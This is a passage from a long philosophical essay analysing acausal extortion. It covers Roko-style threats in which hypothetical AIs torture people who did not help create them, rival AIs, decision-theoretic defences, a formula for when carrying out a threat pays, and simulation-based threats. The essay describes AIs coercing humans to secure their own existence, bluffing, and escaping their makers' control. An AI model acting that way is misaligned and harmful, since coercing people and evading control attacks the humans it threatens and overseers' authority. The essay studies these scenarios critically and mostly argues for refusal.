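Whatever the counterpart does, one more child lives if Roz saves Righty. Causal decision theorists argue the same way for taking both boxes in Newcomb's puzzle. Lewis favored taking both, so by his own standards he could have answered Adams that Roz does make a difference, even to the whole.

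People who would take only the opaque box in Newcomb's puzzle can't argue this way. They will point out that Roz and her counterpart never act alike, so one child lives and one dies in both of the possible outcomes, which are therefore equally good. Hill is undecided about the puzzle, but he accepts that the objection is serious for them.

Pairing Roz with a single opposite is artificial, because she has countless counterparts of both kinds. But evidential decision theorists don't need the pairing. If one of them cares only about the total across all worlds and already knows that total, nothing she does can give her evidence about it.

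This is a problem for Tom. If he reasons causally, as Lewis did, he can ignore Egbert, but then Egbert's threat never gave him a reason to comply. If he worries about correlated decisions, he can't dismiss Egbert's universe just because no signal can reach it. He might still not care about puppies in other universes, and evidential decision theory doesn't require him to. But then his values protect him from the threat, however many universes there are.

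### What is left to decide if every possible world exists

Roz can make a difference in infinite space partly because what happens there is contingent, so a larger or smaller share of the children could have drowned. But if every logically possible world exists, they all exist necessarily, and nobody could have made the collection of worlds different. It is then hard to say what Roz's choice determines.

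Cresswell offers an answer in a footnote. If it is true that Roz saves Righty in a particular world, w, it couldn't have been false, because a world is everything that happens in it, and any difference would have made it another world. So Roz must be wondering whether to save Righty, not whether to save Righty in w. That Roz saves Righty is true in some worlds and false in others. Cresswell compares this to change over time. It is always true that a kettle is cold at noon one day and hot at five past, but the kettle still heats up.

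This is a good answer for someone who cares about what happens in her own world, but it doesn't explain to a pure utilitarian how a rescue improves all the worlds taken together. Hill tries to answer the utilitarian by arguing that if Roz were to save Righty from drowning, no child anywhere would die who would otherwise have lived. But no possible world contains all the possible worlds, let alone all of them with one rescue changed, so Hill has to judge this claim using *impossible* worlds. He argues that in the closest ones, everyone else acts as they would have anyway, because the alternative would require a hidden connection between worlds, which Lewis's metaphysics rules out. This argument won't persuade a philosopher who doubts that impossible worlds can be ranked by closeness.

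Functional decision theory suggests another answer, which is that Roz settles what her decision procedure returns. Suppose that, given her evidence, it returns "row out". This is a mathematical fact, like the result of a long multiplication, so it holds in every possible world. In some worlds, someone who looks exactly like Roz stays on the shore, but that person is following a different procedure or has made a mistake. Even if every logically possible world exists, none contains the same procedure, correctly carried out on the same evidence, with a different result. Roz has to think the matter through to learn the result, and doing so is no more pointless than working out a multiplication whose answer was already fixed.

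To compare her options, Roz has to ask what would follow if the procedure returned "stay on the shore". If it actually returns "row out", she is asking what would follow from a contradiction, and decision theorists don't agree on how to answer such questions. So her situation is not much better than Hill's.

Recombination raises the other difficulty. If any state of mind can precede any movement, then in some worlds Roz decides to row out and does so, while in others she makes the same decision and sits down on the grass. Without weights that favour orderly worlds, her decision would have no particular connection with whether the child lives.

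The same uncertainty applies to the extorter. Suppose it wants the largest possible share of all possible worlds. The size of that share is a necessary fact, like everything else about those worlds. If choices determine nothing about necessary facts, the extorter can't increase its share by threatening Tom, just as Tom can't reduce the total suffering of puppies by buying books. If choices do determine what decision procedures output, the extorter may have something to gain. But then Tom's refusal matters too, because he determines whether people who reason exactly as he does give in to such threats, in every world that contains them.

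## Whether agents with opposite demands cancel out

If Tom's choice matters, he still has to work out whether the threats favour complying or refusing. According to the argument that no single demand deserves obedience, they favour neither, because every Egbert has an anti-Egbert who punishes compliance. Philosophers have already examined this kind of reasoning in the debate about Pascal's wager.

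### From rival gods to rival extorters

In Pascal's wager, God rewards believers with infinite happiness, so belief has infinite expected value even if the probability p that he exists is tiny, because p × ∞ is still ∞. Unbelief has only a finite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* recounts Diderot's reply in 1746 that an imam could make the same argument. Unbelievers would still be worse off than Christians or Muslims, so later critics added a god who saves sceptics and annihilates believers. However improbable he is, he gives unbelief an infinite expected value too, and the wager no longer favours either side.

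In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the objection and argues that it fails. He imagines an urn with 999,999 black marbles and one white one. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and another wins only if the white one is. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, yet it would be absurd not to prefer the first.

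Duncan therefore replaces the infinite reward with a finite one, H, as large as anyone likes. Let p_c be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, and p_s the probability of one who saves only sceptics. The advantage of Christian belief is then

H × (p_c − p_s),

plus some everyday costs and benefits that are negligible next to H. If p_c were 0.00002 and p_s were 0.00001, belief would win easily. So it isn't enough for a sceptic-loving god to be possible. He has to be about as probable as his rival.

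A Big World doesn't rescue the ambitious version. It guarantees that some anti-Egberts exist, but not that they are as common as Egberts.

The numbers mean different things in the two cases. At most one of Pascal's exclusive gods can be in charge of salvation, so p_c and p_s express uncertainty about which of them exists, if either does. Egberts and anti-Egberts can both exist, so their numbers are weights that measure how much of reality each kind makes up. If Tom counts harms in proportion to these weights, his calculation looks like Duncan's, with weights in place of probabilities.

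Somebody is also certain to suffer, no matter what Tom does. In the thread *Is acausal extortion possible*, the original poster complains that the many-gods objection makes matters worse for this reason. If one alien punishes people for ordering vanilla ice cream and another punishes them for ordering chocolate, a customer may order either, but will "get punished either way". A commenter answers that gods who treat everyone well, and worlds with no gods, are just as conceivable. Treating the three cases as equally likely, the commenter puts the chance of a good or neutral outcome at two-thirds. That is reassuring, but the estimate is no better supported than any other guess about the proportions.

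The complaint is correct about the suffering, but a punishment that comes whichever flavour a person chooses gives them no reason to prefer one. The poster is more worried that merely understanding acausal extortion makes a person a more attractive target. Cancellation doesn't rule this out, but it weakens the motive, because an extorter who wants something has little to gain by targeting someone who sees that opposite demands balance.

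### The arithmetic of opposite threats

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents that punish refusal have a weight of one in a million, agents that punish compliance have a weight of 0.9 in a million, and both kinds impose a penalty of a billion units. Multiplying each penalty by its weight gives Tom a weighted penalty of 1,000 units if he refuses and 900 if he complies, so he is 100 units better off complying.

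The result is very sensitive to the second weight:

| Weight of agents that punish compliance | Cost of refusing | Cost of complying | Result of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in a million | 1,000 | 500 | Gain of 500 |
| 0.9 in a million | 1,000 | 900 | Gain of 100 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1,000 | No difference |
| 2 in a million | 1,000 | 2,000 | Loss of 1,000 |

Every row describes a universe in which both kinds of agent exist, but the threats cancel in only one of them.

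The balance needn't be perfect for Tom to decide on his ordinary reasons. If the books cost him the equivalent of 10 units, he should still refuse when the threats favour compliance by less than 10. That requires the two weights to match to within 1%, or to within 0.001% if the penalty is a trillion units instead of a billion. Worse punishments require a more exact balance, and the people who most need reassurance are usually imagining the worst ones.

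One argument for equal weights compares the lengths of the agents' programs. If we swap the words "buys" and "doesn't buy" in the program of an agent that punishes refusal, the new program is just as long, so the two agents weigh the same if weight depends on description length. This is reasonable for agents that exist only because a program specifies them directly. But most agents probably exist because they evolved or somebody built them, and builders don't choose between "buys" and "doesn't buy" at random. Even for agents specified directly, the lengths have to be exactly equal. If the reversed program needs one more bit, its weight halves, and Tom is in the top row of the table.

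Demands that merely differ don't cancel out either, because each needs an opposing demand of its own. According to the philosopher James Cargile, anyone can multiply gods by imagining, for each real number, a god who likes contemplating that number best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* points out that such gods are a problem for Pascal only if salvation depends on getting the number right. If they all save anyone who believes in some god or other, a believer can satisfy them all. Similarly, an agent that wants Tom to buy books and another that wants him to leave his front door open on Wednesdays don't cancel out. He could do both, so he would have two demands to worry about.

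### Rival AIs and divided importance

A version popular on LessWrong involves two AIs that hate each other. AI A tortures people who didn't help create it, and AI B tortures people who helped A. Someone who tries to appease A therefore risks being tortured by B. The opposition seems more natural here than in Egbert's case, because an AI that wants to exist would obviously oppose anything that would exist in its place.

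How much the rivalry protects a target depends on how the AIs treat people who help none of them. Suppose there are ten equally common AIs, and each punishes everyone who didn't help it. A person who helps one of them faces nine punishments, while a person who stays neutral faces all ten, so neutrality is the worst option even though the AIs are enemies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jeff Jordan defends Pascal's wager with a similar argument. A donkey that starves because it can't choose between two piles of hay would do better to pick either one, and an undecided person might likewise do better to pick some god.

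But if each AI punishes only people who helped one of its rivals, a helper still faces nine punishments, while a neutral person faces none. We can't infer from rivalry alone which of these policies the AIs follow. There could also be what Michael Martin called a "perverse master", a god who punishes people for betting on him and rewards people who don't. Jordan's advice to pick one depends on such agents being rare.

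Another LessWrong user argues that importance must be divided among all possible abstract agents. There are so many of them, with such different conditions for reward and punishment, that each can have only a little influence on what anyone should do. Together, they should leave a person's ordinary reasons unchanged. This argument has the advantage of not requiring every agent to have an exact opposite.

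Dividing the same weight among more agents doesn't reduce their combined importance. A million agents with a trillionth of the weight each have a combined weight of one in a million, and if they all want the same thing, they matter as much as one agent with that weight. The argument therefore works only if their demands are independent. Suppose a million agents share a combined weight of two in a million equally, and each tosses a coin to decide whether to punish refusal or compliance. The imbalance will typically be about a thousandth of their combined weight, because random differences grow only with the square root of the number of tosses. If the penalty is a billion units, this leaves a net expected penalty of about 2 units for either refusing or complying, which is less than the price of the books.

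So the threats can nearly cancel without anyone arranging it, provided there are many agents and nothing inclines them all in one direction. If 51% of them favoured compliance and 49% favoured refusal, the gain from complying would be 40 units, and adding more agents wouldn't reduce it. The LessWrong user also restricts the argument to agents that nobody ever builds, and concedes that it doesn't let someone dismiss a particular extorter they expect to come into existence. In a Big World every physically possible extorter comes into existence somewhere, but what matters for Tom is still the weight of the extorters whose treatment of people depends on his choice.

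### Reasons for expecting an imbalance

People who take acausal threats seriously generally accept that opposing agents exist, but say the agents that punish refusal are more common or more relevant. They give three main reasons, each with a counterpart in the debate about Pascal's wager.

Some appeal to simplicity to argue that opposite demands don't cancel out. The philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that an absolutely perfect god is more probable than his rivals, because perfection implies all his other attributes, while the rivals' preferences need further explanation. By the same reasoning, "punish whoever doesn't help me" seems simpler than "punish whoever helps Egbert", because the second rule must include a description of Egbert. However, "punish whoever gives in to a threat" is also a short rule, and an agent that followed it would oppose every extorter without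 needing a description of any of them. Whether agents would adopt a norm against extortion depends partly on what they would gain from it. Builders and evolution also don't necessarily tend to produce simple rules.

A more persuasive reason to doubt that the demands cancel is that almost any AI would want to exist, because it can't pursue its goals otherwise. A god who punishes belief is easy to imagine, but an AI that resents having been created would be a strange thing to build, and it might not try to spread. AIs like AM, which hates its makers, are therefore probably less common than AIs that want to exist. But an AI can want to exist without threatening people over it, so it doesn't follow that most agents punish refusal. AIs that want to exist also want different things. The paperclip-maker wants a future with paperclips, not just a future with some AI in it, so helping to build it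 harms every AI whose place it takes.

A coalition of AIs with inhuman goals could still make a single demand, but its target would have to guess what the members had agreed on. One LessWrong user suggests that AIs with roughly human values might be the largest single group, because people try to build them, whereas failed attempts could produce AIs with many different goals. This suggestion is also speculative, but no more so than the idea of a coalition.

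The remaining reason opposite demands might not cancel out is that Roko's version of the threat is far better known than any version in which an AI punishes people for helping. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who need to coordinate without communicating often settle on whatever option stands out, which he called a focal point. Two strangers who had to meet in New York without having agreed on a place might both go to Grand Central Station at noon. Extorters and targets might converge on Roko's version in the same way.

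Jordan gives tradition a similar role when he suggests ignoring outlandish gods that have no tradition behind them. Paul Saka replies that Pascal's contemporaries knew of Judaism, Islam, Greco-Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could readily have imagined further religions. Fame is an even weaker guide to acausal threats. A distant agent that has never had contact with Earth would know what is famous on LessWrong only if it modelled Earth in detail. An AI built here would know, but it would also know that most people who discussed the threat rejected it, so refusal is at least as famous as compliance. The demand to "help to build it" also leaves open which AI to build. Unlike the strangers in New York, who both want to meet, a target would usually prefer that the extorter never found him.

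The strongest of the three arguments is the one about wanting to exist, and it gives some reason to doubt that the two sides match to within 1%. It doesn't show which side has more weight once rivals, norms against giving in, and agents nobody has thought of are counted.

### Not knowing which side is heavier

Duncan reaches a similar point with Pascal's gods and argues that it is enough. He calls his version of the many-gods objection modest, because it claims only that nobody can tell whether the Christian god (p_c) or the sceptic's god (p_s) is more probable. He grants that scripture gives the Christian god a slight advantage. But he thinks the sceptic's god is slightly more plausible in another respect, because withholding evidence and rewarding people who respect its absence would be less unjust than withholding it and rewarding belief anyway. He also thinks both gods are very improbable,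 so any difference in their probabilities is minute, and he doubts that people can judge which is larger.

Tom has even less to go on, with no scripture, no reports from other universes, and no agreed way of assigning weights. A commenter in *Is acausal extortion possible* similarly argues that we would be guessing if we claimed that benevolent, malevolent or neutral aliens are more common, or that all three are equally common. The poster had suggested that an agent could divide its efforts among possible trading partners according to how probable each one is. That might work for partners who want different things, but it requires probabilities that Tom lacks, and he can't satisfy both an agent who demands that he buy the books and one who demands that he not buy them.

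Not knowing which kind of agent has more weight is different from knowing that their weights are equal. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but ignorance about the draw doesn't make its chance of winning 50%. Treating unknown weights as equally likely can also give Tom contradictory advice. Suppose he sets the weight of the agents that punish refusal at one in a million and treats every value from 0.5 to 2 in a million as equally likely for the agents that punish compliance. The second weight averages 1.25 in a million, so complying loses 250 units on average. If he instead fixes the weight of the agents that punish compliance and spreads the other weight evenly over the same range, complying gains 250 units on average. The advice reverses because he described the same ignorance in a different way.

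Tom could instead use a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Alan Hájek argues that Pascal's wager fails if the range for God's existence includes zero, and Susanna Rinard replies that for any being who might or might not exist, the whole range should lie above zero. In a Big World, Tom could not include zero in either range, because agents of both kinds would definitely have some weight. But the difference between the two weights could still be positive, negative or zero. His estimate of the gain from complying would run from +500 to −1,000, with no most likely value in between.

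Decision theorists disagree about how to choose given such a range. Some would allow Tom to do either. A cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Tom would lose 1,000 units by refusing and could lose 2,000 by complying, so this rule favours refusal. That result depends partly on the assumption that only one weight is uncertain. If both can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2 in a million, each option has a worst-case loss of 2,000 units before counting the price of the books, which makes compliance the worse option.

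Pointing out that 0.9 isn't 1 doesn't defeat a defence based on ignorance, but even a weak reason for leaning one way could matter a great deal when the stakes are large. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about evidential cooperation in large worlds, notes that under acausal influence a small piece of evidence in either direction gets multiplied across a possibly infinite multiverse. Anyone who uses precise probabilities should therefore be surprised if the expected value comes out near zero. Someone who uses ranges can accept that a small clue shifts both ends slightly without moving either past zero.

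### Pascal's mugging

A target could also refuse by arguing that a one-in-a-million chance is too small to dominate a decision, whatever the penalty. Yudkowsky introduced a thought experiment about this in 2007, called "Pascal's mugging". In Bostrom's later version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with twice the money. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer until he is promising 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. Pascal hands over the wallet because he multiplies probabilities by payoffs.

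The mugger in Bostrom's story offers Pascal a finite reward, so objections to infinite values don't help Pascal. The possibility that the mugger is a malevolent magician who tortures people for paying doesn't cancel the possible reward, because the mugger has asked for the wallet. People who ask for something usually want it, so his request is some evidence that he would reward paying, even if his promise is absurd. Tom has no such evidence, because an acausal extorter makes no request that Tom can hear.

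Philosophers have proposed several ways for Pascal to justify refusing the mugger. He could ignore probabilities below some threshold, put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be, or hold that the mugger is less likely to keep a more extravagant promise. With a ceiling of a million units on the penalty, compliance in the original example would gain Tom only 0.1 units, which isn't worth the price of the books. A threshold would let Tom ignore both kinds of agent without knowing which is more common, but one in a million is a rather high threshold. Aviation regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and few passengers would want a looser standard.

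All these policies are controversial, and a threshold is harder to apply in a Big World, where even a very unlikely extorter exists somewhere. In *Is acausal extortion possible*, a LessWrong moderator suggests that people should weight the experiences of their selves across the multiverse by measure, and that what happens in a tiny part of reality "isn't very relevant".

The moderator's advice works for a target who is worried about himself. If a millionth of the people in exactly his situation will be punished, he can treat that as a one-in-a-million chance of being punished himself, and ignore it if he ignores other risks of that size. The advice works less well if Tom is worried about the puppies. He knows that some of them will suffer, and a small share of an infinite universe still contains infinitely many puppies. To ignore their suffering, he needs a view about what he owes distant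 animals, or a reason to think that buying the books would harm as many puppies as it saved.

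## When carrying out a threat would pay

The weights Tom compared, such as one in a million for agents that punish refusal, cover only agents that actually carry out the punishment. An agent could exist, want Tom to buy the books and hope that he is afraid of it, yet not punish refusal. Hurting puppies after Tom has refused takes time and energy that Egbert could put into something he wants. Existing, even in infinitely many places, gives Egbert no reason to do it.

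If an extorter has a reason to punish targets who refuse, that reason comes from its policy. Suppose targets can foresee whether the extorter would carry out the punishment, and more of them comply if it would. A policy of punishing might then gain the extorter more than it loses by carrying out the punishments. We can write down when this happens for an extorter that wants as large a share of worlds as possible.

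### Gains and costs of punishing

Follow-through pays only if the extra share of worlds that compliance would bring, times the change in compliance that depends on real follow-through, exceeds the share of worlds in which the extorter exists, times the fraction of targets who refuse, times the cost of punishing. In symbols,

G × d > E × r × c.

- G is the extra share of worlds the extorter would have if every target complied instead of none.
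- d is the fraction of targets who comply if the extorter would really punish, but would refuse if it only seemed that it would.
- E is the share of worlds in which the extorter exists, and so has punishing to do.
- r is the fraction of targets who refuse.
- c is the cost of punishing all of a world's targets, as a fraction of what that world is worth to the extorter.

The extorter in the earlier invented example exists in 1% of the relevant worlds if all targets refuse and 1.1% if they all comply, so G is 0.001. Suppose that 1% of targets comply, so r is 0.99 and E is still almost exactly 0.01, and that punishing costs a millionth of a world. The right-hand side is then about one part in 100 million. Dividing by G shows that d must exceed about 0.00001, or one target in 100,000, for carrying out the threat to pay. Since 1% of targets comply, this means that more than about one in every thousand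 of those who comply must be doing so because the punishment is real.

That is a low bar. Roko's first commenters were right that punishing people wastes resources, but an agent with a whole world at its disposal may hardly notice the waste. The bar moves a good deal if we change the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Smallest d that makes punishing pay |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 |
| Punishing costs a thousandth of a world | 1 in 100 |
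| The extorter exists in 50% of worlds, rising to 50.1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 99% of targets comply | 1 in 9 million |

In the second row, only one target in 100 complies, so practically all of those who do would have to be responding to real punishment. In the last row, nearly everybody complies, which leaves hardly anyone to punish, so carrying out the threat takes few resources.

The third row shows why it is partly true that an extorter that already exists has no use for threats. The worlds it already occupies count only against punishing, because a policy of punishing commits it to punishing in all of them. But their share matters, rather than their number. A universe twice as large, with twice as many extorters and targets, has the same E and G, so discovering that the universe is infinite doesn't in itself change whether punishing is worthwhile for the extorter.

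### A dog and a sign

d measures only the compliance that depends on the extorter actually punishing people, which is easy to confuse with the effect of the threat as a whole. Suppose a householder puts up a sign that reads "Beware of the dog". Burglars who go by the sign stay away whether or not there is a dog, so a householder who cares only about burglars can save the cost of feeding one. The dog is worth having only if burglars listen for barking. Similarly, fear could make 1% of targets comply while d remained zero, if the same people would have complied with an extorter that never punished anyone.

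An extorter that follows causal decision theory always puts d at zero, as Bob would if he followed it. It might still want to become an agent that carries out its threats, so that people take its later threats seriously. One LessWrong user argues that this would only cover predictions people make after the change, so the agent would have no reason to punish anyone for a decision made before it existed. Someone who fears such threats replied that an AI might already follow another decision theory when it becomes powerful. That is possible, but it is a further assumption about how the AI came about.

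Yudkowsky thinks the threat fails even if the extorter doesn't follow causal decision theory. In a 2014 statement quoted in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post by a LessWrong moderator, he points out that the AI would most like people to believe the threat while it uses no resources to punish them. He compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, where a player does best by convincing the other that cooperation will be met with cooperation, and then defecting. To rule this out, the other player must know a great deal about how the first one thinks. Two AIs might know each other that well, but according to Yudkowsky, nobody on Earth knows that much about a future AI. He asks why anyone would try to learn it, since doing so would give a blackmailer a reason to carry out its threats.

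The moderator adds that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI would require simulating it in great detail, and that "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." The moderator would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying.

But even a poor model of the extorter could be enough to make punishing pay, because the threshold in the example above is only one target in 100,000. For punishing not to pay, people's guesses have to be almost completely unrelated to whether the extorter would really punish. There is a decent case that they are, because frightened people typically got the idea from a forum post, an article or a friend, and those would have been the same if the extorter were bluffing.

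*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reports that its author knows roughly 100 people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried about extortion. This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression of their acquaintances, but people who know the subject well are probably the best able to tell a real threat from a bluff, and these people don't seem inclined to comply.

None of this applies to dealings between AIs. A commenter on the same post agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but is "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, when both parties might be able to model each other properly.

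### Whether a rough model is enough

A LessWrong user who fears that such threats work on humans replies to Yudkowsky that whether a superintelligence punishes anyone depends on the argument for punishing, which a human can follow, and on almost nothing else in its mind. If the human and the AI both work through the argument correctly, they must reach the same conclusion, just as a child and a supercomputer must agree on seven times eight. If the AI could work through the argument and then reject it, the argument was unsound and the human was wrong to find it convincing. A similar reply compares the AI to a chess program. Someone who could never predict the program's next move can still predict that it will usually give up a pawn rather than a queen.

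This answers the point about planet-sized brains well, but it is weaker as an argument that the AI would punish anyone. Seven times eight is 56 whatever people believe, but whether punishing benefits the extorter depends on whether targets can tell real punishment from a bluff. The extorter has a reason to punish if enough targets respond only to real punishment, and a reason to bluff if they respond equally to both. A human who works through the argument correctly therefore arrives at the condition above, and still has to find out what d is.

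The version of the argument that moves directly to the conclusion that the AI would punish people leaves out the possibility that it is bluffing. Anyone who follows this version is modelling a simpler agent than the AI he fears, so his conclusion might be wrong about the AI even if it is right about the simpler agent.

The reply shows that d could be above zero without anyone understanding the AI in detail, but not that d is above one in 100,000, or above whatever the bar would be with realistic numbers. A LessWrong commenter suggests writing out a program that concludes it should give in to an acausal threat, then checking whether each step of its reasoning is valid. That would be more informative than further analogies, which have made up most of the debate so far.

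### Refusing as a policy

Targets who can tell a real threat from a bluff can still bring d down by refusing both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate this with a blackmailer who can predict her victim. She has a program that would publish information incriminating them both, costing each of them $1 million. Once started, the program sends the victim a letter, and only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop it from publishing. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

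Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying once the letter has arrived, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. The blackmailer can foresee this, so followers of either theory get letters. Under functional decision theory, the victim asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "refuse" to such a letter. The blackmailer would have predicted this and would not have run the program. So her policy is to refuse even after receiving a letter, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her one.

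If the predictor sometimes makes mistakes, a policy of refusing can cost money. Suppose there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average (0.09% of $1 million), which is less than the $1,000 that a payer always loses. With a 0.11% chance, refusing would cost $1,100, and functional decision theory would recommend paying. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, apparently a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.) The theory therefore recommends refusing blackmail only when that policy costs less on average than paying.

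The same reasoning applies to acausal threats. Someone who would refuse even a real threat adds nothing to d. If fewer than one target in 100,000 would respond to real punishment, the extorter in the example has no reason to punish anyone, including those who refuse.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a policy is rational. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented functional decision theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory's advice about blackmail "insane". He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen again. Because it is too late to avoid being blackmailed, Schwarz thinks this person should obviously pay. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* similarly objects that the theory sometimes recommends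 an option that is certain to turn out worse than another.

Schwarz adds that people can deter blackmailers without functional decision theory. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse on purely causal grounds, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. Schwarz also points out that followers of the theory would do badly if someone set out to punish them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere. They claim an advantage for theirs only in problems where the outcome depends on what an agent does and not on the reasoning behind it.

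Schwarz's objection is stronger for Alice than for Tom. Alice has read Bob's program and knows that he will punish her, so she is in much the same position as someone who has received the letter. Tom has received nothing. If he reasons causally, he has no reason to give in to an agent he can't affect. If he follows functional decision theory, he can ask which policy would make threats against people like him worthwhile. Both approaches can lead him to refuse, though their supporters disagree about the letter.

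Neither theory has shown that a stubborn extorter would back down. An extorter can have a policy too, such as punishing refusal no matter how many people refuse. If it and its targets are equally stubborn, the targets suffer and the extorter uses resources on punishments that gain it nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the difference between choosing acts and choosing policies matters in problems with several agents, but set it aside. In his angry 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called it an "obvious equilibrium" to accept beneficial acausal trades and ignore acausal blackmail, but conceded that a formal proof would have to wait for a better version of his theory.

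### Whether people can hold to a policy

Frightened people may also doubt that they can hold such a policy. The LessWrong user who thinks a rough model is enough agrees that defiance is generally better, but admits that he might give in if the punishment were bad enough. He also worries that people who began to take the threat seriously before they met the arguments for refusing are too late to commit themselves.

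If functional decision theory is correct, people who follow it don't need to have made a commitment in advance, because they always act as they would have committed themselves to act. Decision theory doesn't establish whether an anxious person can reason like that under pressure.

But a weak-willed person who gives in out of panic would also give in to a convincing bluff. He increases the number of people who comply but not d, so an extorter that reasons well has no more reason to punish anyone than it had before. The people who would give it a reason are those who comply only after establishing that it would carry out the threat, which takes knowledge and probably a fairly calm mind.

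### Norms among distant agents

The mathematician Andrew Critch, whom *Worrying less about acausal extortion* also quotes, thinks it is a mistake to picture just one extorter and one target. If distant agents can deal with each other at all, there are probably very many of them. A civilisation would then do better to work out what most of them would accept than to bargain with them one at a time, and it could join others in refusing certain kinds of dealing, as countries do in an embargo. Critch expects the most widely shared norms to concern consent and respect for boundaries. In one of his examples, a distant civilisation should get consent before filling another's surroundings with copies of itself. An extorter that tries to frighten people into building it would seem to break that norm.

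Agents could hardly reach such agreements by simulating each other, because a full simulation of another agent would include its simulation of the first, and so on without end. Critch proposes that they use proofs. Let x stand for "everyone keeps the norm" and □x for "it is provable that everyone keeps the norm". Suppose the agents provably follow a rule under which

□(□x → x) → x.

That is, everyone keeps the norm if it is provable that a proof of everyone's keeping it would be enough to make it true. A result called Payor's lemma then shows that they do keep it:

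1. By ordinary logic, x → (□x → x).
2. What provably follows from something provable is provable too, so □x → □(□x → x).
3. Together with the agents' rule, this gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 is now proved, so □(□x → x).
5. By the agents' rule again, x.

So agents that know each other's rules can agree without an endless regress. But the lemma works for any x, so the agents could use it to agree on extorting humans just as well as on leaving them alone. The case against extortion therefore depends on what the agents want.

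A norm against extortion would raise c, the cost of punishing. If breaking the norm made the extorter lose a thousandth of each world where it punishes, punishing would be worthwhile in our example only if practically all compliance depended on it.

Critch's critics doubt that the norms would protect humans. One reviewer argues that an agent with little to fear from others has less reason to treat them well, that humans may not be advanced enough to count, and that our treatment of animals might already have disqualified us. Another commenter suspects that many participants would be AIs that escaped their makers' control, which makes it harder to guess what they would agree on. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey the norms. The user who fears extortion suggests that AIs might enforce norms among themselves while treating humans much as humans treat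 microbes when they wash their hands.

This last suggestion doesn't fit well with the same user's claim that a rough model is enough. If a rough understanding of an AI's reasoning makes a person open to extortion, it should also be enough for that person to take part in the norms. And if humans understand too little to take part, they probably can't tell a real threat from a bluff. An AI could still exclude humans for being weak, since weak people can still recognize a real threat. But then the norms would depend on power, and Critch's comparison with moral philosophy would lose much of its appeal.

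### Agents that punish without an incentive

All of this concerns agents that weigh gains against losses. A Big World also contains agents that punish out of spite or by mistake. A general policy of refusal doesn't get rid of them, because they aren't responding to an incentive.

Many malicious agents hurt their victims whatever the victims do. *Functional Decision Theory* discusses an old story in which a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He could flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, but Death predicts him perfectly and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the man should stay in Damascus, because he will die either way and staying saves him the money. Likewise, an agent that will torture puppies whether or not Tom buys the books gives him no reason to buy them.

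Evidential decision theory can get this wrong, as another case in the same paper shows. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true writes to ask for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she is going to pay, or if there are termites and she isn't. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But paying doesn't remove any termites. It only affects whether she gets the letter when the house is sound or when it has termites. Causal and functional decision theory both recommend against paying, and they would also recommend against Tom buying the books merely because buyers tend to live in universes with luckier puppies.

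Agents that punish refusal by a fixed rule, at any cost and however many people refuse, are a harder case. Nobody can deter such an agent, but a person could escape its punishment by complying, provided that its treatment of him really depended on what he did. However, the agent has no motive that would make its rule more common than the reverse. The best reason for expecting demands to be unbalanced was that almost any AI would want to exist, and that reason doesn't apply to agents that gain nothing by punishing. Builders or accidents may still have produced more agents with one rule than with the other, but a target can't tell which rule is more common from the fact that both exist.

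## Whether a distant agent could simulate people here

An extorter in another universe can't physically affect Tom. But if it can simulate people in detail, it might run copies of him with his memories, in surroundings that look like New York. It would have complete control over the copies. None of them could tell that he wasn't the original, so Tom would have to worry that he was one of them.

This is the strongest reason to think that a distant agent isn't harmless, because it gets around two defences. Someone who cares only about himself can ignore puppies in Egbert's universe, but he can't ignore his own punishment. And causal decision theory tells Tom to disregard agents he can't affect, but an agent that is running him isn't one of those. If he is a copy, refusing may cause his punishment in the ordinary way. (The theory still gives the *extorter* no reason to make copies, since nothing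 it does to them changes what the original does.)

### One original and nine copies

Suppose Tom learns that somebody has made nine perfect copies of him. All ten have the same memories and are in identical rooms. Tom may know everything about the ten rooms and still not know which one he is in. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. If he gives each possibility equal weight, he has a 10% chance of being the original. If whoever made the copies will punish every copy who refuses a demand, refusing gives Tom a 90% chance of being punished.

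The philosopher Adam Elga defends equal weighting with a story about Dr. Evil, who learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender, though Elga isn't entirely comfortable with this conclusion.

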